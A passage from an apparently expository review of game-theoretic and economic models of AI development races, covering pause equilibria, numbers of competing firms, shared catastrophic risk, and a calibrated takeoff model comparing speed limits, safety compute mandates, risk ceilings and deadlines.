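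The sudden switch between evenly matched states comes from the restriction to two choices. At *C* = 2, each state gets 0.50 if both pause, while a state that races alone gets 0.45, so pausing looks stable. But a state that could lower its safety level from 1 to 0.95 would get 0.53. If states can choose any safety level between 0.85 and 1, the model has only one equilibrium for each value of *C*, which removes the trust problem. The jump also disappears, because both states race fully until *C* reaches 3.25, then raise their safety levels steadily, and pause completely from *C* = 4.

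Roussel and colleagues expect that a middle option would be rational only in a narrow "Goldilocks-zone". The range from 3.25 to 4 is indeed narrow, but the option of cutting corners slightly also makes a complete pause unstable at every value of *C* between 1.6 and 4. They defend the two-choice model by arguing that governments make coarse decisions. A treaty could make that assumption more realistic if inspectors could detect small violations, because a state would then have to either comply fully or break the treaty openly.

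They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes polls, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Much of this shows that people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race, which is what *C* measures.

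A higher *probability* of catastrophe has mixed effects in the model, because the same number determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it provides. If racing carries a 30 percent risk instead of 15, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause if *C* is at least 0.6. But a state whose rival races will pause only if *C* is at least 21, up from 8.9 at 15 percent.

### More competitors and more resources

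Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and their results still switch at a critical market size, measured by the number of firms. The switch therefore cannot come from restricting firms to two choices. Below the critical size, firms expect to benefit from AGI, and giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of doom. Above it, firms race towards an AGI that they expect to harm them, and more resources raise the risk.

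A simplified version, invented for illustration, shows why both changes can happen at the same point. The probability of doom equals the share of resources that the winning firm spent on speed, so the risk curve is a straight line. AGI arrives at a rate equal to the firms' total spending on speed, and each firm's chance of being first equals its share of that total. The winner gains 1 if AGI is safe, every firm loses 1 if it is not, and the discount rate is 1. The table gives the equilibrium for firms with either 1 or 10 units of resources each.

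| Number of firms | Doom risk, 1 unit each | Doom risk, 10 units each | Average value of AGI's arrival to each firm, 10 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | +0.18 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 29.1% | 30.8% | −0.24 |

A firm that hurries ends the race sooner and gives up whatever it could expect from letting the race continue. With two firms, AGI is good for each firm on average. More resources bring AGI closer, which makes continuing the race worth more, so each firm hurries less and spends a larger share on safety. With five firms, AGI is bad for each firm on average, because each has only a one-in-five chance of the prize but suffers from any disaster. More resources still bring AGI closer, but this now makes continuing the race worth less, so a firm has less to lose by hurrying.

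In this version, the critical number of firms is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to the loss. If doom is 100 times as bad as winning is good, even three firms exceed it. Behaviour barely changes at the critical number, but the advice to a government reverses, because funding every firm reduces the risk in a market of two and increases it in a market of five.

Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that expects to lose from AGI may still race, because a catastrophe would affect it whether or not it was in the market, so it might as well try to win. She suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. According to the article, if one firm credibly commits to slower, safer development, its rivals should slow down too. By contrast, a rival in the two-developer game with the exponential curve cut its own effort in response.

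The switch in the simplified version comes from the number of firms and the size of the prize, but it also requires smooth risk. Suppose that AGI is safe if the winner spent at most a fifth of its resources on speed, and disastrous otherwise. As in the threshold version of Armstrong and colleagues' race, every firm then spends exactly up to the limit and the risk is zero, so there is no critical market size. The exact match between the two changes is less robust, because if risk depended on the amount spent on safety instead of the share, extra resources would still reduce risk at the point where AGI's expected value reached zero.

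More competitors do not always make a race more dangerous, either. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player decides how far to loosen the restraints on its technology, and a catastrophe happens if the most reckless player crosses an unknown threshold. In one example, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and a technology 1 percent stronger than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time. If risk rises linearly up to a high enough maximum, Polborn's formula gives a 42 percent risk of catastrophe with two players, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten.

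When a player has many rivals, a small increase in its strength is less likely to win it the prize, but in Polborn's model the increase still adds to the danger no matter who wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, which happens less often when there are more teams. Whether a government should worry about additional competitors therefore depends on whether losing projects can also cause a catastrophe. Polborn's percentages describe the safest equilibrium, but there is always another in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because a player that restrains itself while others do not gives up strength without reducing the risk.

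### When shared ruin drops out of the comparison

Roussel and colleagues find that a sufficiently costly catastrophe makes states pause. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race already under way, the cost of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Safety improves smoothly with research time τ, and the probability that AGI is safe is

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

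If the learning rate λ is 0.1 a year, this probability is 39 percent after five years, 63 percent after ten and 85 percent after 19. A player that deploys AGI pays *I*. If the AGI is safe, it is worth *V*, of which the rival gets a share *S*. If it isn't, both players lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is.

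Suppose that π = 0.85, *I* = 1, *S* = 0 and *D* = 100. Leading is better than following once *V* passes 1.2, but the leader doesn't break even until *V* reaches 18.8. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At *V* = 10, for example, the leader expects to lose 7.5, but the follower expects to lose 15. If *D* rises to 1,000, the upper end of the region rises to 178, but the lower end stays at 1.2.

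Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country can expect to survive if neither side strikes first. Striking first would bring ruin, so a larger *D* does deter a country from doing it.

The cancellation also occurs in the pause-or-race example. If the rival races, the term −0.15*C* appears in both of the developer's payoffs, but if the rival pauses, it appears only when the developer races. Tan compares leading with following, which assumes that someone will deploy now. At *V* = 10, two players who both wait get zero for now, which is better than the leader's expected loss of 7.5. *D* is then a reason to wait, as long as each player is confident that the other will wait too.

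That confidence may not last. Once *V* is high enough for deployment to be worthwhile, each player wants to move just before its rival. If both can foresee that moment, each has a reason to move slightly earlier, then earlier still, which can bring deployment forward to the lower end of the suicide region. Tan similarly argues that monitoring removes the pressure if it proves a rival is years from deployment, but may trigger a last-minute sprint if it proves the rival is almost ready.

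The sudden deployment in Tan's model comes from the winner-takes-all prize, but the suicide region depends on risk that falls gradually. If AGI were certain to fail before a known amount of safety research and certain to work afterwards, nobody would deploy too early, because the leader would pay *I* and win nothing. If nobody knows how much research is enough, π again rises gradually and the suicide region returns.

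A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an additional reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. With *D* = 100, a player that believes its AGI would be safe with 85 percent probability and its rival's with 80 percent expects to gain 5 from deploying first, even if AGI has no economic value. This exceeds the deployment cost of 1. *D* no longer cancels, and a larger *D* speeds up the race.

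Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the leader liable for an extra loss of 2*D* if its AGI proves unsafe, which would delay deployment until the two players together could expect to benefit. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral that large. But because the proposed collateral would be lost on any uncertified deployment, whether or not a disaster followed, it needs to be only 2(1 − π)*D*, which is 30 in the example instead of 200. The other remedy is to share the prize with the follower, who would need 48 percent of it in the example, so a token share would achieve little.

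Competition can also cause delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may wait too long to deploy because they want to learn from a rival's deployment without risk. In Tan's model a follower cannot learn this way, because the first deployment ends the game. Tan's conclusions therefore suit a single decisive system better than a series of products whose failures society can survive.

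### Is the AI race a prisoners' dilemma?

People who doubt that AI developers or governments could agree to stop often call the race a prisoners' dilemma. In the 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher argues that this is wrong if catastrophe is likely or costly enough. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. Winning safely is worth *W*, losing to a safe rival costs *W*, and a catastrophe costs both sides *D*. If the probability that the winner loses control is *q*, a side that builds alone expects

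(1 − q)W − qD

This is negative once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), and not building is then the best reply to a rival that doesn't build. The cutoff is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the cutoff, both sides can keep an agreement not to build without penalties, provided each can verify that the other is complying. The post points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

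The post responds to Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that AI has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but under the assumptions of people worried about AI, building a superintelligence is the same as firing it. A country that stopped could not retaliate if its rival secretly built a safe one, so Ash concluded that stopping makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. In the post's calculation, the cutoff is 50 percent only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. Above the cutoff, a country is deterred by the danger of its own AI, without any threat of retaliation.

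Ash's fear of losing raises how sure each side must be that the other will refrain, but it doesn't change the type of game. Suppose that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, losing is as bad as winning is good, and *q* is 15 percent. Each side should then refrain only if it is at least 63 percent sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, it must be 84 percent sure. If losing is only as bad as winning is good but *q* is 11 percent, just above the cutoff, it must be 90 percent sure.

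One reader of the post questioned the ratio of *D* to *W*. A leader might value winning almost as much as survival, for instance because they hoped superintelligence would cure ageing in time. That would raise the cutoff towards 50 percent. The reader also thought losing to a rival with similar values might not be so bad, which would make trust easier.

Tan makes a different objection, which applies equally to Abraham and colleagues' coordination game and to the post. The countries in the coordination game choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's players already expect their rival to press ahead. The two positions are compatible because mutual racing is also an equilibrium of the coordination game. Tan's players are already in that equilibrium, and the post describes a better one that they could move to together.

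Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, defends the prisoners' dilemma. He models the United States and China and finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium of the one-shot game. If an agreement limited only development, the two countries would still be tempted to sabotage each other.

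The post also gives each side only two choices, to build superintelligence or not. If a country could instead take many small steps, each adding a little danger and a large enough advantage, an agreement could fail even if building superintelligence outright would not be worth the risk. Negotiators would then have to agree on which steps count as building, and be able to detect them.

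## Speed limits, deadlines and risk ceilings in a calibrated AI race

Negotiators who want to limit small steps towards superintelligence have to decide how much delay is worth asking for. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantified this with a model of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. Gan's two companion papers use the same model, and risk is smooth in all three papers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is about whether a regulator can limit both danger and delay, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is about who should give up the computing power that extra safety research needs.

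### The takeoff model

Capability, *F*, runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when it surpasses top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A lab divides its computing power, or compute, between capability research, safety research and customers. Its total compute, *K*, doubles every six months whatever it does. If a share *x* goes to capability research, capability grows at the rate

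dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here φ(*F*) is the research productivity of the current model, which rises tenfold over the takeoff. A lab that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is fairly short because the slower lab has more compute when it reaches the later stages.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects against every later danger. The hazard rate is

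λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets is state risk and the second is step risk. Knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. A year of safety research using 5 percent of compute adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at any given capability and speed by 64 percent. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. Raising that share from 5 to 25 percent therefore speeds up learning by only 62 percent.

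Several of the best-known numbers are inputs to the model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and that a system of outside risk assessments and limits would lower that probability to about 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and infers from it how productive safety research is. Gan also assumes that state and step risk contribute equally at full speed, and that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only about three months to cross.

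The speed of the race is an input too. Gan chose the strength of competition so that three racing labs would put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months. The model's results therefore show how much other arrangements would change that speed and the 75 percent risk.

### Why three labs go so fast

Let *V* be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if every lab finished one month later. A lab that waits alone achieves only *V*/*N*, where *N* is the number of labs. Waiting also postpones its income, at a monthly discount rate of *r*, and lowers its chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership. It is therefore willing to wait another month only if *V* is at least

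Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan uses *r* = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. A lab one year ahead then has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning. The formula gives 0.0825, with 0.0025 from ordinary discounting, 0.005 from the hazard externality and 0.075 from the contest.

A common rule sets one research share for all the labs. One of them then wins the prize at any speed, and the calculation includes the whole hazard, so another month is worthwhile if *V* is at least 0.0025. The rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff puts only 0.06 percent of compute into capability research. The takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 5.8 percent. This rule is best only for the labs, because the calculation leaves out what customers gain and what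 everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

The share of the gap that the contest explains depends on whether we first remove the contest or the labs' undercounting of the hazard they create. Without the contest, the risk is 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the gap. If we instead keep the contest but make each lab count the full hazard from its own research, the risk is 33 percent, and the contest explains only 39 percent. The two forces reinforce each other because a lab that counts one third of the hazard it creates gives three times as much weight, relative to that hazard, to every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning.

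The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and the contest's share of the gap, averaged over the two orders, falls from 65 to 44 percent.

### Slowing down and spending more on safety

The 5.8 percent figure assumes that the labs can take 51 months longer than they would in a race. The AI Futures Project estimates that a foreign rival would need only about a year to catch up if the leading labs stopped. If a common rule can add at most 12 months, it lowers the risk only to 47 percent.

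A government could instead leave speed alone and require every lab to give a quarter of its compute to safety. In Gan's model, the labs respond by racing harder, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls to 53.6 percent. This leaves no compute for customers, but the labs lose nothing because the model omits revenue during the takeoff. Real labs need that revenue, so the model probably exaggerates how much of a safety mandate's effect they would undo.

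The next table combines these results with one from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which has the same baseline.

| Probability of catastrophe | 5% of compute for safety | 25% of compute for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common speed limit, 12 months' delay | 47% | 16% |
| Common speed limit, no deadline | 5.8% | 4.1% |

Both speed limits in the middle row put 7.7 percent of compute into capability research and finish after 30 months. They differ only in how much of the freed compute goes to safety instead of to customers. If the labs have only a year to spare, either a speed limit or a safety requirement alone misses much of the possible benefit. Gan's comparison of 53.6 with 4.1 percent makes the speed limit look more powerful than it would be within that year.

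### One careful lab, or one shared frontier

If one of the three labs adopts the 0.06 percent research share alone, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one the common rule would achieve. That lab removes nearly all of its own third of the risk, but the other two thirds hardly change. If the rivals did not respond, the risk would be about 61 percent.

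A voluntary promise by all three labs to observe the common rule would not hold either. At the rule's slow pace, another month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.0025, far below the 0.0825 a competing lab requires to justify waiting, so each lab would speed up again.

Open source removes both causes of racing if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All labs then work from the same frontier, so there is no contest to get ahead. Each lab's research also moves that shared frontier, so the ratio of its effect on the danger to its effect on the arrival date is the same as for the whole industry. In equilibrium, the labs together do no more capability research than under the common rule.

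Real publication would fall short of this ideal. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does, and research it never publishes gives it a private reason to speed up. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out. A country worried about losing its lead would find publication a poor substitute for a speed limit.

### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Each company promises three layers of checks: monitoring its models' capabilities and alignment, having an internal team check that these controls work, and using an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

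*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu, while Anthropic's chief executive said it was only "a start". The accord's text leaves open whether its steps will become law.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its research share and gains as much from speed as before. Making the same four layers compulsory would not change that. The audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. The 53.6 percent figure gives a rough idea of how much they might lower it, though the comparison is generous because the accord does not require any particular share of compute for safety. If audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would race faster, which would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of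 the improvement.

The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the set-up, because each lab chooses its research share once and so cannot respond to audit results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms respond to what they see, and outside evaluators can make an agreement on pace sustainable. The accord could help in this way only if the companies learned about one another's progress, but it does not require them to publish audit results. It also contains no agreement on pace for evaluators to verify.

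A binding limit on research would raise antitrust questions. Gan suggests treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

### When slowing down adds risk

The case for delay depends on the risk curve. Slowing down still prolongs exposure to state risk, but here it also lets a lab reach each later capability level with more safety knowledge. Delay reduces total risk only if that knowledge lowers risk by more than the longer exposure raises it.

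Suppose that state risk, before any protection, is a constant 5 percent a month and that there is no step risk. Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, as in Gan's baseline, however fast capability advances. An 18-month takeoff then has a 37 percent risk and a 30-month takeoff has a 42 percent risk. The slower takeoff is riskier because it has the same risk over the first 18 months, followed by another 12 months of exposure.

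If the same 37 percent risk falls entirely in the final step to top-expert AI, taking 30 months lowers it to 15 percent, because the labs take that step with more knowledge. Safety research is equally productive in both cases, so the opposite results come from where the risk falls.

The first result also requires the danger to end when the takeoff does. Gan assumes this because an AI still under control at that point might help align its successors. If the same state risk continued indefinitely and knowledge kept growing at the same rate, finishing later would make no difference.

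*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests what happens if safety research achieves nothing, holding the full-speed risk at 75 percent. The 7.7 percent research share raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Making labs do their research with 21-month-old models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the added delay comes near the end, when the frontier model is most dangerous. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even without any learning, because the first model carries little danger and the compute that accumulates during the pause lets the lab pass through the later levels faster. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 13.

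An early pause is also usually best when safety research works. Amodei argues that stronger models make safety research much more productive, which would be a reason to pause later. In the takeoff model, however, even tripling productivity does not make a later 12-month pause better than an immediate one. Waiting is clearly better only if, in addition, half of the early knowledge becomes useless for the strongest models. The best pause then starts at about month 9 and lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

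### Where the calibration fails

In some cases, no strength of competition makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium, so the method Gan used to fit the race breaks down. This happens if

- a full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months
- the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent
- state risk makes up more than about 79 percent of the full-speed hazard
- safety research is so weak that the 12-month pause would leave a risk above about 49 percent.

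The first two cases are quite plausible. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for takeoff length range from 9 to 18 months, and median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers range from 5 to 10 percent.

A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month of waiting exposes the world to more of it. With an 18-month takeoff, another month at a 50 percent research share lowers cumulative hazard by 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through exposure. With a 9-month takeoff, the reduction is 0.110 and the increase is 0.064.

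At a full-speed risk of 10 percent, another month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.0063. Discounting and the hazard externality alone require a reduction of 0.0075, so labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a prize. The claim that the contest causes most of the racing therefore does not hold at the risk levels the typical surveyed researcher expects.

The race persists despite these failures. With competition at its baseline strength and a full-speed takeoff of 9 or 12 months, labs put 95 percent of their compute into research, and the risk is 77 or 79 percent, respectively. The assumption about safety research matters more. If safety research produces no knowledge, even a common rule would not slow the labs down, because in this calibration delay would only increase the risk.

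### Prices versus quantities

A regulator who does not know how productive safety research is must choose what to fix and what to leave uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* relates this choice to Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*, which compares taxing an activity with limiting its amount.

Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant, and each tonne it cuts costs more than the last. Cutting the *q*th tonne costs either *q* dollars or *q* + 40 dollars, with equal probability, and only the factory knows which.

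First suppose that every tonne emitted does $70 of harm. A tax of $70 a tonne leads the factory to cut 70 tonnes if its costs are low and 30 if they are high, which is ideal in both cases. If the regulator instead orders a cut of 50 tonnes, the factory cuts 20 too few or 20 too many, and the mistake costs $200 either way.

Now suppose that the first 50 tonnes emitted are harmless and every tonne beyond that does $500 of harm. An order to cut 50 tonnes is ideal whatever the factory's costs. With the $70 tax, a high-cost factory would cut only 30 tonnes and do $10,000 of harm to save itself $1,600. The regulator could prevent this by raising the tax to $90, but a low-cost factory would then cut 90 tonnes and waste $2,800.

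A tax is better when harm rises steadily, because a factory can adjust to its costs and a moderate error in the quantity does little damage. A fixed limit is better when harm rises steeply near a known point. In general, it is better to directly control whatever would do the most damage if it went wrong.

### Ceilings, compute rules and deadlines

The two main instruments in the AI model differ in much the same way as a tax and a quantity limit, although neither is a tax. A risk ceiling caps the monthly hazard and lets the length of the delay depend on how productive safety research proves to be. A rule on compute shares fixes when capabilities arrive and lets the risk vary. By Weitzman's logic, a risk ceiling is better if slightly too much hazard would be disastrous, and a compute rule is better if slightly too much delay would be.

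A deadline limits how late each capability may arrive, because a rival could overtake at any stage. A compute rule can guarantee that the deadline is met, but a risk ceiling might not.

The risk ceiling in the calibrated example is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The lab develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling after 13 months. It then slows just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute into safety research. The table compares this approach with two compute rules. All three delay development by exactly 12 months if safety research is as productive as expected. The full-speed risk is 75 percent in both cases.

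| Rule | Expected productivity: delay | Risk | A quarter of that: delay | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling | 12 months | 64.5% | 52 months | 95.1% |
| 7.7% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 12 months | 16.4% | 12 months | 59.7% |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 12 months | 20.2% | 12 months | 54.5% |

The ceiling does badly on risk as well as on delay. It starts to slow the lab only when the models are already dangerous and little time remains to learn. If safety research is weak, the lab then keeps dangerous models just below the ceiling for years. Even 30 months at a monthly hazard of 0.0492 gives a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, so capping monthly risk limits total risk only loosely. A cap on cumulative hazard would limit total risk directly.

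The comparison assumes less dangerous models when safety research is less productive, so that the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent. If the models stay equally dangerous and safety research is half as productive as expected, the full-speed risk is 93.5 percent. The risk ceiling then lowers it to 88.1 percent, but this requires almost 33 months of delay.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also compares the rules under ten versions of the safety technology, adjusting each rule to use one year. The ceiling reduces risk more than the fixed compute shares do in only two versions. In one, safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, and the ceiling lowers the risk by 65 points, compared with 63 for the fixed shares. In the other, learning depends on the amount of compute used for safety research instead of its share, and the reductions are 74 and 71 points. Delay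 late in development is valuable in both versions because safety research achieves the most then. In four of the other eight versions, the ceiling makes catastrophe more likely than it is at full speed.

### Keeping both promises

A regulator may want to promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. Without any protection, the final model's state risk would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve it almost six times. This takes about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows if all compute goes to safety research and productivity is as expected. If productivity is below 57 percent of the expected value, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

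A policy called "learn-then-replay" comes close to this limit. The lab spends the first 12 months on safety research alone, while its compute quadruples. It can then repeat the full-speed development path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, and put the rest into safety. Both promises can be kept this way as long as productivity is at least 69 percent of the expected value. At 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. It is unknown whether both promises can be kept when productivity is between 57 and 69 percent.

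Customers would get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of their services over five years. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as expected, the loss would fall to 4.1 percent, with 7.5 months of initial learning. Research that measures the productivity of safety work therefore has a value of its own, because it reduces the loss to customers from meeting a given guarantee.

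Learn-then-replay is a compute rule designed to satisfy a risk ceiling. A government could use a ceiling to decide how much safety it wants, then write the rule in terms of compute, which inspectors can observe more easily than the probability of catastrophe. Inspectors would still have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is hard because the same work can serve both.

The extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares the two by the services customers lose. Taking compute from customers does not delay any capability, while taking it from capability research gives knowledge more time to grow but delays the finished AI and its services. In the baseline, customers lose less if the compute comes from them, provided they will receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute after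 the takeoff. Otherwise, some should come from capability research as well.

A lab that takes compute for safety research from its customers should do so early, because early knowledge protects more of the takeoff and customers gain more from compute once models are better. If customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent without any delay. However, the paper finds that capability research is a better source of compute than customers if it uses more than 64 percent of compute at full speed. In Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers, which suggests that the compute should come from capability research. The calculation covers a single regulated lab, so it leaves out any response from rivals.

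### What a hard threshold would change

None of the three papers includes a hard threshold, so the following conclusions are inferences. Suppose there is no danger until the final AI, which is safe if every lab has accumulated at least 2.58 units of safety knowledge and otherwise certain to cause a catastrophe. A lab that devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety research takes 30 months to accumulate that much.

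With the threshold, a moderate speed limit would not lower the risk. On the smooth curve, stretching the takeoff to 27.7 months lowers it from 75 to 53 percent. A safety mandate would become much more effective with the threshold. If 25 percent of compute went to safety research, labs would reach the threshold in 18.5 months, hardly later than they finish in the original race. Labs that knew where the threshold was would have no reason to finish sooner, as in the threshold version of Armstrong and colleagues' race.

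The case for a binding common rule would also weaken. As in the two-developer game with a known threshold of 2, the labs would need reassurance more than penalties, and one lab's restraint alone would achieve nothing. Audits like those in the accord could reassure the labs if they shared the results. Gan's conclusion about the accord is therefore one of those that depend most on risk being smooth.

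Open source would be riskier if catastrophe became possible at a threshold level of capability than if risk rose smoothly with capability. Anything labs published below the threshold would be safe in itself, but an outsider could then build on it and cross the threshold alone. If risk rose smoothly, the same outsider would add only a little danger.

With a capability threshold, a ceiling based on measured hazard would give no warning, because the hazard would stay at zero until the lab crossed the threshold and might then be far above the ceiling. Under a rule on compute shares, the lab would cross on schedule whether or not it was ready. Weitzman's second case supports a direct limit on capability, set in advance below the threshold. Setting this limit requires knowing roughly where the threshold is. If nobody knows, the expected risk rises gradually again, and the trade-off between learning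 and exposure returns.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also treats the harm from delay as a threshold. A 12-month delay is acceptable but a 13-month delay breaks the promise, although the year is only an estimate of how long a rival would need. If the chance of being overtaken rose gradually, a risk ceiling that sometimes led to a 14-month delay would be less of a failure. The ceiling would still leave far more risk than the compute rules in most versions of the model, so a softer deadline would narrow the gap between them without reversing their ranking.
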